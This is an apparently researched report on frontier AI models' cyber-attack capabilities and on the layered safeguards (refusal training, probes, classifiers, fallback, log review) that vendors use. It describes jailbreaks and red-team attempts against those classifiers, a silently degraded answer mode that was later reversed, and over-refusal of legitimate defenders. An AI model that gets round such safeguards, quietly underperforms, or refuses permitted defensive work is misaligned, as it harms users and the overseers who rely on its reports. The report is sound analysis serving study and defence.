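The costs were low. The researchers made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD for less than $20,000 in total, finding the 27-year-old flaw and producing several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the cost of the discovery is closer to that of the whole search. The work on FFmpeg took several hundred runs and roughly $10,000. A criminal gang could easily afford these sums, though a teenager would struggle to.

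Reports from companies with early access are mostly enthusiastic. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said it got a year's worth of penetration testing from leading models in under three weeks. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed 142% more flaws rated high or critical in April than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May.

It is hard to know how much of that increase was due to the model. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's access programme for defenders, included up to $100 million in usage credits, and other companies were also spending more on the same work. An older model with the same budget might also have found many flaws.

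The best check on this is curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners over the code, so most of the flaws that earlier tools could find were gone. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. This result is not conclusive, because curl is only one program and among the most heavily checked in the world. But it supports Epoch AI's view that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in judging which flaws were real and serious.

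Mozilla's experience with later models suggests the opposite. Brian Grinstead, an engineer there, told Pogorelec that each round of work with Claude had left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox, yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discovery figures. If newer models were only finding bugs that older ones had lacked the budget to reach, the number of discoveries should have fallen.

### Whether smaller models could have done it

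Soon after the April announcement, AISLE, a security start-up, gave the flaws that Anthropic had showcased to small, cheap open-weight models. In a summary quoted on the forum Hacker News, it reported that the models "recovered much of the same analysis". AISLE concluded that ability in this field doesn't rise smoothly with a model's size, and that the advantage lies in the system that experts build around a model. AISLE builds such systems, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the experiment was useful.

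However, the models had much less to do than Mythos Preview. A commenter in the same discussion noted that two of the open-weight models did well when they were given the relevant code in isolation. Mythos Preview had to find that code inside a large program. For illustration, suppose a program has 10,000 functions, or separate pieces of code, and one contains a serious flaw. A small model might recognise the flaw every time it sees that function, but if it also wrongly flags 2% of the sound functions, someone has to check about 200 false alarms along with the one real discovery.

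AISLE's test showed that small models can recognise these flaws, but not that they can search a whole program at a useful cost or write an exploit afterwards. The Firefox results are strong evidence that they can't write the exploit, since even Opus 4.6, a far larger model than those AISLE had in mind, almost always failed to.

The result still matters for misuse because software around a model can do part of the searching and checking. A well-organised group could perhaps make up for a weaker model with better tools and more runs. Open-weight models are also improving, and AISI has measured the best of them at four to seven months behind the leading closed models.

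### Breaking into a simulated network

An exploit gets an intruder into one program on one machine. A damaging attack on a company usually takes many more steps. Testers measure a model's ability to carry out these steps on cyber ranges, simulated networks with several connected machines. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a small company's network. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take human experts 20 hours.

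In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and Opus 4.6 came second with 16. Neither model finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. AISI warned that this doesn't show Mythos Preview is bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the office part of the network.

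A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three. The first result was therefore out of date, even though no model with a new name had been released. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, and performance was still climbing at that limit. At Mythos Preview's list price of $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, a full attempt would have cost between $2,500 and $12,500 before any discounts. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40, according to Anthropic, so the same number of tokens would cost between $800 and $4,000. The price of an attempt fell by about two thirds in seven months while the models became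 more capable. Low success rates are therefore less reassuring than they look, since a 30% chance per attempt gives an 83% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. Against a real company, though, the first failed attempt might alert someone, and later attempts would then no longer be independent. AISI's first two ranges had no defenders.

### How long a task models can complete

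Percentage scores become less informative as models approach 100%, so AISI also measures the length of task a model can complete, which it calls a time horizon. A task's length is the time an expert would need to complete it. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds in 80% of attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from autumn 2025, had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes.

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown from its starting value *h₀* to

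h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' time horizons were doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. At the February rate, a 16-minute horizon would take almost two years to reach eight hours. Mythos Preview arrived just over six months after Sonnet 4.5 and solved all six of AISI's tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt.

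Those six tasks are the weak point of the measurement, because there are so few of them and hardly any have timings from human experts. AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks in the whole collection and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. No task in the collection takes longer than 12 hours, so it can't show where the newest models begin to fail. AISI had to restrict each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, because without that limit success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. The results therefore understate what models can do, especially recent ones, which make better use of a larger token budget.

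The trend looks fairly solid. AISI's February estimate of the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. Results from METR, a research non-profit that measures the same thing for general software work, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. AISI doesn't treat the curve as a forecast, and it is unsure whether the spring models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

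### The models of autumn 2026

Anthropic published scores with Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 that allow a rough comparison of the current models. In CyScenarioBench, by the security company Irregular, the model has to carry out an attack from start to finish, as in a cyber range. Fable 5.2 has no separate entry in the table because it is the same model as Mythos 5.2.

| Model | CyScenarioBench | CVE Rediscovery |
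|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 76.3% | 89.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, safeguards off | 67.6% | 81.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 61.7% | 78.3% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 61% | None given |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | None given | None given |

Opus 5.5 beat Mythos 5.1 on both tests, although Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5.1 to vetted users two months earlier. The comparison with OpenAI's model is less reliable. Anthropic notes that each company's CyScenarioBench score comes from a different set of tasks, though Irregular told Epoch AI in June that the companies' numbers were comparable. Google's Gemini 4 has no score in either column. Its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, but that is weak evidence of how Gemini 4 would perform.

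OpenAI's strongest results come from GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold. According to the overview, with suitable tools and access, Astra can find zero-days in many well-defended systems and develop new attacks on them without step-by-step human direction.

An outside test supports much of that. For *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, AISI built a range with stronger security than The Last Ones. AISI also left out the usual planted route, so there was no guarantee that an attacker could get in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the National Cyber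 Security Centre, the British agency that advised AISI on its harder ranges, responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

This removes one of the main objections to the April results, that the model was only following a path someone had designed for it. Zero Energy is still a simulation, and its defences reflect AISI's idea of how a well-protected company would defend itself.

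Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* was more cautious about the same model. It found that Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, and judged that its use in attacks could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The three organisations probably mean different things by a well-protected system; otherwise, this result is difficult to reconcile with OpenAI's description of Astra and with the Zero Energy result.

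GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all of Irregular's short tests of finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it scored 52% on evading detection, against 51% for Sol. An intruder who sets off an alarm may have only minutes before someone shuts off the access, so against a company that watches its network closely, Astra may be a smaller advance over Sol than its exploit scores suggest.

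## How refusal training and classifiers are meant to work

Suppose a hospital technician asks Claude Fable 5 to look for security flaws in the hospital's appointment-booking program. The model may decline, because Anthropic trained it to refuse requests that look harmful. A separate screening system may block the request or cut the answer short, in which case an older model usually takes over. Anthropic normally keeps the exchange for at least 30 days to search for signs of misuse and close accounts. Someone with a stolen copy of the program could send the same words, so these safeguards have to work without information about who is asking.

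### The model's own refusals

Before release, developers do refusal training by giving the model large numbers of requests and rewarding it for declining the harmful ones and helping with the rest. OpenAI says the aim is to refuse whatever would enable clear abuse while staying as helpful as possible for teaching and defence. The training adjusts the model's weights, which store both its tendency to refuse and its ability to write exploits.

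The model can see the whole conversation, which helps when a user splits a harmful plan into separate requests. In one test in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, presenting each as a separate technical question. Mythos 5 declined the later requests because of what its earlier answers already added up to. A model needs the same skill to notice when a series of requests is leading to a computer break-in. The reviewers also found that Mythos 5 sometimes gave more technical detail at the start of a conversation than the opening question called for. A model that does this may already have given some help by the time it recognises a bad purpose.

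A model learns to refuse from training examples, so it can fail to refuse a request unlike them. It also can't check the technician's claim to work for the hospital. Because the same model judges the request and does the work, anyone who persuades it to comply can use its full ability, which is a good reason to have a separate system check the conversation too.

### The probe and the classifier

Anthropic added two checks to Fable 5. A small detector called a probe screens all traffic using the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. This takes little extra compute because the model has to compute those numbers anyway. If the probe flags something, a second language model that Anthropic trained for this job examines the conversation. The system uses both results to decide whether to block it.

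To train this classifier, Anthropic collected examples of forbidden security conversations and added variants that imitate the jailbreaks it worries about most. It then ran automated attackers against the classifier and trained it further on their attempts. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because those tasks make large-scale abuse possible.

According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers check files, web search results and whatever the model has stored from earlier conversations, as well as what the user types. A technician could therefore get blocked because a folder she uploaded contains notes on an old break-in. The classifiers also check the model's answer and can stop it partway through.

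Anthropic sorts security requests into four categories for these classifiers:

| Category | Examples | Intended handling on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, wiping data, sabotaging power or water systems, hiding an intrusion | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good users |
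| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, studying logs after an incident, taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly do some of the things it prohibits. It blocks these activities because attackers gain far more from them than defenders do. These classifiers don't cover fraud and scams that involve no malware, though other classifiers cover some of the topics that these exclude.

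The scheme is weakest on requests like the technician's. Her request is high-risk if only Fable could find the flaws and low-risk if other models could too, but nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until somebody has found it. The classifier has to predict the risk from the request or wait until there is an answer to check. The same request also becomes less risky as other models improve, so Fable should eventually be allowed to find flaws that it was not allowed to find in June.

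The classifiers don't always match the table in practice either. Taking malware apart is in the benign category, but Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a page about reduced blocking for vetted users, warned in October that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis. The same page lists finding vulnerabilities "in your own source code" among the uses open to everyone, but again the classifier can't check whether the code belongs to the user.

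### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) divides requests more simply, into harmless, ambiguous and harmful. Searching for vulnerabilities counts as ambiguous, and asking for a chain of exploits counts as harmful. The classifiers are supposed to block both. Because classifiers make mistakes near the boundary between harmless and ambiguous requests, Anthropic also blocks requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful. These deliberately blocked requests are the safety margin.

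A classifier of this kind usually scores each request by how likely it is to be harmful, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking starts. A lower cut-off widens the margin without changing the classifier.

Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much wider than for any earlier model, mainly because mistakes had become more harmful now that the underlying model was so much better at attacks. Anthropic also wanted to release Fable's other abilities quickly, and lowering a cut-off takes less time than building a more accurate classifier. It made the same choice in biology, where it blocked almost every query at launch.

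The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks are narrow and get only one kind of request past the classifier. If that request lies inside the margin, it was probably harmless anyway. Without a margin, the same failure would let through an ambiguous or harmful request.

The safeguards also disrupt harmless work by ordinary users. At launch, Anthropic reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average includes people who used Fable to write letters or fix spreadsheets, so it is a poor guide for people in security, who should expect high fallback rates even on routine tasks, according to the help page. A rate per session is also hard to compare with a rate per request. If each request had an independent 0.1% chance of being blocked, a session of 50 requests would have about a 5% chance of at least one block. Programmers are affected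 too, and more so since late June, because the classifier that Anthropic retrained in response to a report from Amazon flags harmless coding requests more often.

Forrester, a technology advisory firm, predicted in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) that security teams would soon be sharing ways around the fallbacks with each other. A safety margin that frustrates honest experts also gives them a reason to try to bypass it.

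### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Even a very accurate filter blocks mostly legitimate requests if malicious ones are rare. In a hypothetical set of 1,000,000 security requests, 1,000 are malicious. One filter catches 990 of these (99%) and wrongly blocks 19,980 of the rest (2%). A stricter filter catches 999 (99.9%) and wrongly blocks 79,920 (8%).

| | First filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
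| Malicious requests blocked | 990 | 999 |
| Malicious requests missed | 10 | 1 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 19,980 | 79,920 |
| All requests blocked | 20,970 | 80,919 |
| Malicious share of blocked requests | 4.7% | 1.2% |

In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are malicious, *t* the share of malicious requests the filter catches and *f* the share of harmless ones it wrongly blocks, then

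malicious share of blocked requests = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When one request in a thousand is malicious (*p* = 0.001), the share of blocked requests that are malicious depends mainly on *f*, the fraction of legitimate requests wrongly blocked. For half of the blocked requests to be malicious, the first filter would have to reduce *f* from 2% to about 0.1% and still catch 99% of the malicious requests.

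The stricter filter catches nine more malicious requests but blocks 59,940 more harmless ones, or 6,660 for each additional malicious request caught. Whether it is the better choice depends partly on how much harm it prevents. Each of the nine requests might have shut down a hospital, or they might have come from teenagers who would soon have given up. It also depends on how many of the 59,940 harmless requests came from defenders.

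A second check reduces the number of harmless requests blocked, which is one reason to pair a probe with a classifier. Suppose a slower, more accurate model examines the 20,970 requests that the first filter stopped, releases 90% of the harmless ones and keeps 99% of the malicious ones. About 3,000 requests would remain blocked, a third of them malicious. The second model would also wrongly release ten malicious requests that the first filter had caught, bringing the total missed to 20.

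A better classifier misreads fewer requests. But if a technician and a thief send the same words and files, the classifier still has to block both or neither.

Later versions of Fable block less. Axios reported that with Fable 5.1, in September 2026, some users could see roughly 60% fewer security interventions per session, and that interventions on medical or biology questions would fall by 85%. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* described the 60% as a cut in false positives. The two measures differ, but they give almost the same number when nearly all blocked requests are harmless. Neither shows whether the classifier became more accurate or Anthropic simply narrowed the safety margin, because neither measures how many harmful requests the classifier now misses.

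### Fallback to an older model

When Fable's classifiers block a security request in one of Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 normally answers it in the same conversation. The user gets a notice, a label shows which model wrote the answer, and Opus stays in place until the user switches back. Users can turn off this switching, in which case the conversation pauses and they can reword the request. Developers who build Fable into their own products have to set up the fallback themselves. If they don't, they get a refusal that names the classifier responsible, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

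The fallback makes a wide margin much less disruptive. In the invented example, 19,980 people with harmless requests would get an answer from a slightly older model instead of no answer. They might hardly notice the difference when debugging, but the technician could lose the ability she needs for a difficult search through a large program.

A malicious user may also get help from the older model, so the fallback can only be as safe as that model. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, which block prohibited and high-risk security uses, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*. A request that falls back is therefore screened a second time. Anthropic defends Fable by arguing that it gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 already did. This marginal-risk argument works only if Opus 4.8 was safe enough to begin with.

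With Fable 5.2, blocked requests about biology, chemistry and AI development go to the newer Opus 5, but blocked security requests still go to Opus 4.8. The help page doesn't explain the difference. A likely reason is that Opus 5 is too good at security work, since it wrote full exploits in more than half of its attempts in Anthropic's Firefox test.

Fable blocks some requests without a fallback, such as attempts to extract its private reasoning. Since September, Anthropic has also charged for some requests that its classifiers refuse before the model has written anything, to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive. It charges for these refusals in biology, AI development and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model) because its false positive rates are lowest there. Security requests refused at that stage remain free, which suggests that the security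 classifier still blocks many people by mistake.

### The downgrades that users didn't know about

Anthropic announced the security fallback when it launched Fable 5. The complaint in June 2026 was about a different safeguard, which covered requests related to developing advanced AI models. Fable's system card disclosed that the model would handle these requests less well without telling the user. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, said the disclosure was buried in a 319-page document. AI researchers were angry, partly because they thought the policy would hold back their work and partly because they would have been unable to tell when it applied to them.

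Within two days of the launch, Anthropic apologised and promised that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as security and biology requests already did. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it to learn where it triggers, so it has to be robust. A hidden one can be narrower and ship sooner, with very few false positives. Anthropic called its choice of a hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff".

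The explanation has some merit, because every notice gives an attacker a little information. But in security work, a hidden downgrade would itself be dangerous. If Fable did a worse job on the technician's code without telling her and reported that it had found nothing, she would probably conclude that the booking program was safe. With a notice, she would at least know to get the code checked some other way.

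### Retained logs, later review and suspension

The safeguards described so far run while the user waits and mostly concern one conversation, but some misuse shows up only across many. For example, three accounts at an insurance company might start asking about a bank's login system, always at four in the morning. Each question might pass as ordinary security work, but together they suggest that somebody has stolen the employees' passwords. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions stolen business accounts as misuse that is hard to detect without monitoring over time.

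This is why Anthropic introduced its retention rule with Fable 5. The company keeps all prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models for at least 30 days, then deletes them unless a safety investigation or the law requires keeping them longer. It has promised not to train new models on business customers' data and to log every time an employee looks at it. Automated systems do most of the reviewing. An earlier Anthropic safeguards plan paired real-time classifiers with more powerful ones that searched for jailbreaks afterwards, when checks can take longer because nobody is waiting for an answer. The reviews can help Anthropic block new jailbreaks and correct false positives.

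If a review confirms misuse, the developer can suspend the account. At OpenAI, automated systems and people both play a part in these decisions, which depend on how severe the misuse is, whether it has happened before and what the law requires. A suspended user may still have another account. If the model has already supplied a working exploit, a review after the fact also comes too late for the first victim. Such reviews are more useful against someone who needs the model's help for weeks.

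Many businesses disliked the rule. Some had contracts under which Anthropic kept none of their data, and Forrester pointed out that the new rule overrode those contracts for any traffic to Fable or Mythos. Banks and law firms handle information that they may not be allowed to leave with a supplier. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that companies such as Microsoft had restricted their staff's use of the models.

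That headline overstates what changed in September. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists the models under the rule, still gives 30 days as the default retention period and includes Fable 5.2. Eligible business customers can use Fable with no retention until a new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, is ready. Under that system, customers can keep the logs in cloud storage they control. Anthropic's software searches the logs for patterns of misuse and sends any warnings to the customer's own staff, so nobody at Anthropic needs to read the data.

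For the insurance company with the stolen passwords, this might work better than the old arrangement, because its own security team knows who should be working at four in the morning. It would work badly if the people misusing the model ran the company, because the warnings would go to them. Choosing customers carefully reduces that risk, and the real-time classifiers stay on either way.

OpenAI is trying to solve the same problem. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a test of Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrow warning signal without the prompts or answers behind it. This protects privacy well, but it gives OpenAI less information for deciding whether a warning is a false alarm.

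### Why developers rely on several layers

The design OpenAI described in December 2025 has much the same parts as Anthropic's. OpenAI trains its models to refuse and monitors its products for malicious activity. When it finds some, it blocks the answer, sends the request to a safer or less capable model, or refers the case for enforcement. It also hires outside experts to attack the whole system as a determined adversary would. The biggest difference is that Anthropic has published a list of categories that lets customers predict roughly what Fable will block, while OpenAI's description does not specify which requests lead to which response.

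Google's Frontier Safety Framework mainly covers whether to release a model, a decision that depends partly on what competitors have already released. Anthropic's comparison with Opus 4.8 is narrower because it uses a model whose safeguards Anthropic controls.

None of these companies can guarantee that nobody will get past its filters, and Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. A classifier learns from a finite set of examples, but people can phrase a request in endless ways, so attackers can keep looking for one the examples didn't cover. The developer could block more requests, but a setting certain to stop every harmful one would also stop the technician, a drawback OpenAI warned of in 2025.

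Anthropic's stated goal is therefore to make the remaining jailbreaks take so much time and effort that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them on a large scale. This is defence in depth, which combines several imperfect layers so that each can stop attacks that another misses. A person who gets past the model's training still has to get past the probe and the classifier. Someone who gets past all three leaves a record, and their failed attempts make it easier to spot.

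Extra layers add less protection when they miss the same requests. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their mistakes are unrelated, one harmful request in 1,000 gets through all three. But a request that looks innocent enough to pass one layer will often pass the next. If the second and third layers each miss half of the harmful requests that reach them, 25 in 1,000 get through.

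Developers can lower that number by giving the layers different information. Fable's probe uses the model's activations, the classifier uses the text of the conversation, and later review uses patterns across accounts. But the refusals and the probe both depend on how the same model processes a request, so whatever gets a request past the refusals may well get it past the probe too. Later review is probably the least likely to make the same mistakes, which helps explain why Anthropic kept its logs even though this annoyed some of its largest customers.

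## Tests of whether models refuse the right requests

A model's safeguards can fail by letting it help an attacker or by making it refuse someone who is defending a system. A test that covers only one of these failures is easy to pass, because a model can refuse everything or answer everything, depending on the test. According to Scale Labs, part of the testing company Scale AI, safety tests rarely balance the two. Its own FORTRESS test pairs each adversarial prompt with a harmless one to measure excessive caution as well.

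### Scale AI's misuse prompts

In September 2026, Scale AI gave six models 1,849 prompts that people had written to get help with cyber attacks. Each test consisted of one prompt and one answer. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability, including reconnaissance, exploitation and data theft, and used 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Another language model judged each answer, marking it as a violation if it served an attack and was specific enough to act on.

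Oathout and colleagues report that an open-weight model had the highest violation rate, at 44% of the prompts (about 814). Every closed frontier model stayed under 16% (fewer than 300), and the two best stayed under 1% (at most 18). Someone refused by the best models can therefore download one that answers nearly half the time. These counts don't measure how good the answers were, though. Code can be specific enough to act on and still not work, and a weaker model probably writes more code that fails.

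All the prompts asked for misuse, so the percentages also don't show whether the two best models would refuse the hospital technician who wants to find flaws in her own booking program.

Scale AI's full scoring scheme gives each conversation two scores. Request posture is what the user asked for, and capability uplift is how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm. Graders decide the posture before they read the answer, because the answer affects how malicious the prompt looks. Suppose a user asks which machines on a network still run an outdated program. If the model replies with instructions for updating them, a grader would probably take the user for an administrator. If it replies with an exploit, the same question looks like an intruder's, and the grader may blame the user for the model's mistake.

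The scores together determine how serious a failure is. A working scanner is a medium finding if the user asked to check his own code, but a critical one if he named a target. When a request names a victim, the model fails as soon as it describes a method. A cover story, such as a claim to be a penetration tester, doesn't improve the posture score. This makes sense when nobody can check the claim, but the scheme therefore treats a real penetration tester the same as an impostor.

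Scale AI tests for excessive caution by writing four versions of one topic and checking that the model becomes more careful as the risk rises. The scheme in Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* also scores how much an answer would improve the user's defences. This helps with requests that are both risky and useful, such as one for a demonstration exploit to check that a patch works. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues for basing refusals on the content of a request, partly because frontier models' current refusals are inconsistent.

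### How often OpenAI's models comply

For its own models, OpenAI has an internal test made up of requests for advanced security work, such as building chains of exploits, bypassing logins and gaining higher privileges on a machine. The test measures how often a model responds. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives these results:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
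|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for approved defenders. Its Blue tier removes the separate filters that screen security requests, and its Red tier gives access to models OpenAI trained specifically for security work.

Removing the filters raised the completion rate by only half a percentage point, so nearly all the refusals on this test must come from the model's own training. That is why OpenAI had to train a different model to remove them. The filters may still matter a lot against someone who has got past the refusal training, but these rates don't measure that.

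OpenAI wants the standard model to decline this work and the specialised one to do it. In one published example, a user asks for a tool that bypasses a Mac's protection for stored passwords and reads the browser's cookies, small files that can keep someone logged in to a website. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. The test would count that as a completed request whether the user was a security tester or a thief.

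The older Cyber model answered only 57.3% of requests, which was a problem for approved users. OpenAI acknowledges that security researchers had run into persistent refusals.

### Refusals that hit defenders

The most detailed evidence on this failure comes from a student contest. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), who also work for Scale AI, analysed 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. They count every refusal as a mistake because every prompt came from an authorised defender. That standard is a little too strict, since one published example is a request for a tool that tries default passwords across a whole network, which would look like an attack to anyone who didn't know about the contest.

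The models refused 12.2% of prompts. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.2% and Meta's open-weight Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. Prompts with words such as "exploit" and "payload" were refused 2.72 times as often as those without (30.5% against 11.2%). The models also often refused some of the most useful work, including 43.8% of requests to harden systems and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware, but they refused no requests to analyse logs.

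The strangest result is that models refused more often when students said they were defenders or had authorisation, 21.8% of the time compared with 11.6% otherwise. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate such claims with jailbreak attempts. But students may also have mentioned their authorisation mainly when asking for something risky. To separate the two explanations, the researchers removed the claims from the refused prompts and tried again. The refusal rate for prompts that had originally included a claim fell to 13.7%. This supports their explanation, though not conclusively, because models' answers vary from run to run. Some refusals would probably have disappeared even with the original wording, and the researchers don't report rerunning the prompts unchanged.

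The study's highest rate, 50%, is for prompts that combined a claim of authorisation with attack vocabulary. This figure deserves little weight, because the study's other rates imply that the group contained only about ten prompts.

The count of refusals is also uncertain. The researchers used a program that searches for phrases typical of refusals, so an answer that helped in full but warned that the code "could be used for" harm would count as a refusal. Three of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand and counted 70 refusals, where the program had counted 100. They disagreed with the program on 40 answers, so 35 of its 100 refusals were false alarms and it missed five real ones.

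Campbell and colleagues conclude that their rates are upper bounds. However, in the full collection, the program passed about seven times as many answers as it flagged. If it missed refusals among the passed answers at the same 5% rate, the missed refusals would nearly offset the answers it wrongly flagged. The 12.2% total could then be about right even though roughly a third of the answers counted as refusals were not refusals. Comparisons between smaller groups would be less reliable than the total.

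All three models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. But Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders still faced high refusal rates across frontier models in August. In an example OpenAI published for GPT-5.5, a defender asks for a demonstration exploit for a known flaw to confirm that a fix works. With default access, the defender gets a refusal or a notice that the system has flagged the chat as a possible security risk.

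A refusal can do the most damage during a break-in, when defenders have little time to rephrase a question or apply for access. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio says that staff at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, couldn't use frontier models while responding to an incident. OpenAI's own models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Goller doesn't describe what the staff asked for or how much time they lost. He believes Daybreak Blue solves this problem. It may do so for ordinary incident response, but the 2.0% completion rate suggests that it would help little with more advanced requests.

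Some users think the false positives are worth it. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi was annoyed that Fable wouldn't discuss its own system card, but argued that the practical alternative to Fable falling back to Opus 5% of the time was using Opus all the time. That argument is weaker for defenders, who should expect the fallback more often.

General tests of excessive refusal can miss a high refusal rate on harmless security requests. In June, Anthropic ran Fable 5 on harmless prompts about sensitive subjects, and it refused 0.01% of them through the API and 0.49% in the Claude app. Those prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages, so the average could be low even if the rate in security is high.

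In September, Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on security work. It sampled real security traffic from older Opus models and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 had, though still more than Opus 5. The test is weak if the language model tends to make the same mistakes as the classifier, because it may then label the same harmless sessions as suspicious and leave them out.

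Fable 5.1 also blocks less because Anthropic changed the rules to let all users search source code for flaws. The classifiers still block searches of compiled programs, the form in which most software reaches its users. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. That is a reasonable guess about who is asking, but the rule also blocks a hospital that wants to check a compiled program it bought.

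### One prompt or a whole session

Most of the tests so far use single prompts, but an attacker with an agent would work through many steps. For this reason, *Proprietary Problems*, by Cisco researchers Conley and Chang (2026), tested closed models with both single prompts and longer conversations. The longer conversations produced a different ranking of the models and different failures. The models that did best on Scale AI's 1,849 prompts may therefore not be the safest in a long session. AISI has built multi-step tests of fraud and cybercrime for the same reason.

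Long sessions also give safeguards more information to act on. When Anthropic ran the browser-exploit test ExploitBench on Fable 5, its classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average. A test that stopped after the first answer would probably have missed many of these blocks, as well as any useful work the model did before them.

Anthropic's automated red team has up to 400 turns to get a model to complete short attack tasks. It succeeded on 5% of the tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7, each with its default safeguards. Some of the tasks are simple and have defensive uses, so Anthropic doesn't regard the 5% as a significant weakness. The 57% for Opus 4.8 may be more troubling, because Fable falls back to that model.

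### What outside red teams achieved

Anthropic expects its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and it invited outsiders to test this. Some of the companies it hired attacked a version of Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, and the table includes those tests under Fable 5.

| Tester | Safeguards | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours | A jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws |
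| AISI | Fable 5 | About two more days | Some steps of longer attacks, but no reliable completion |
| Public bounty | Fable 5 | About 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one task; none universal |
| 10a Labs | Fable 5 | About 20 hours | No success on a ransomware task |
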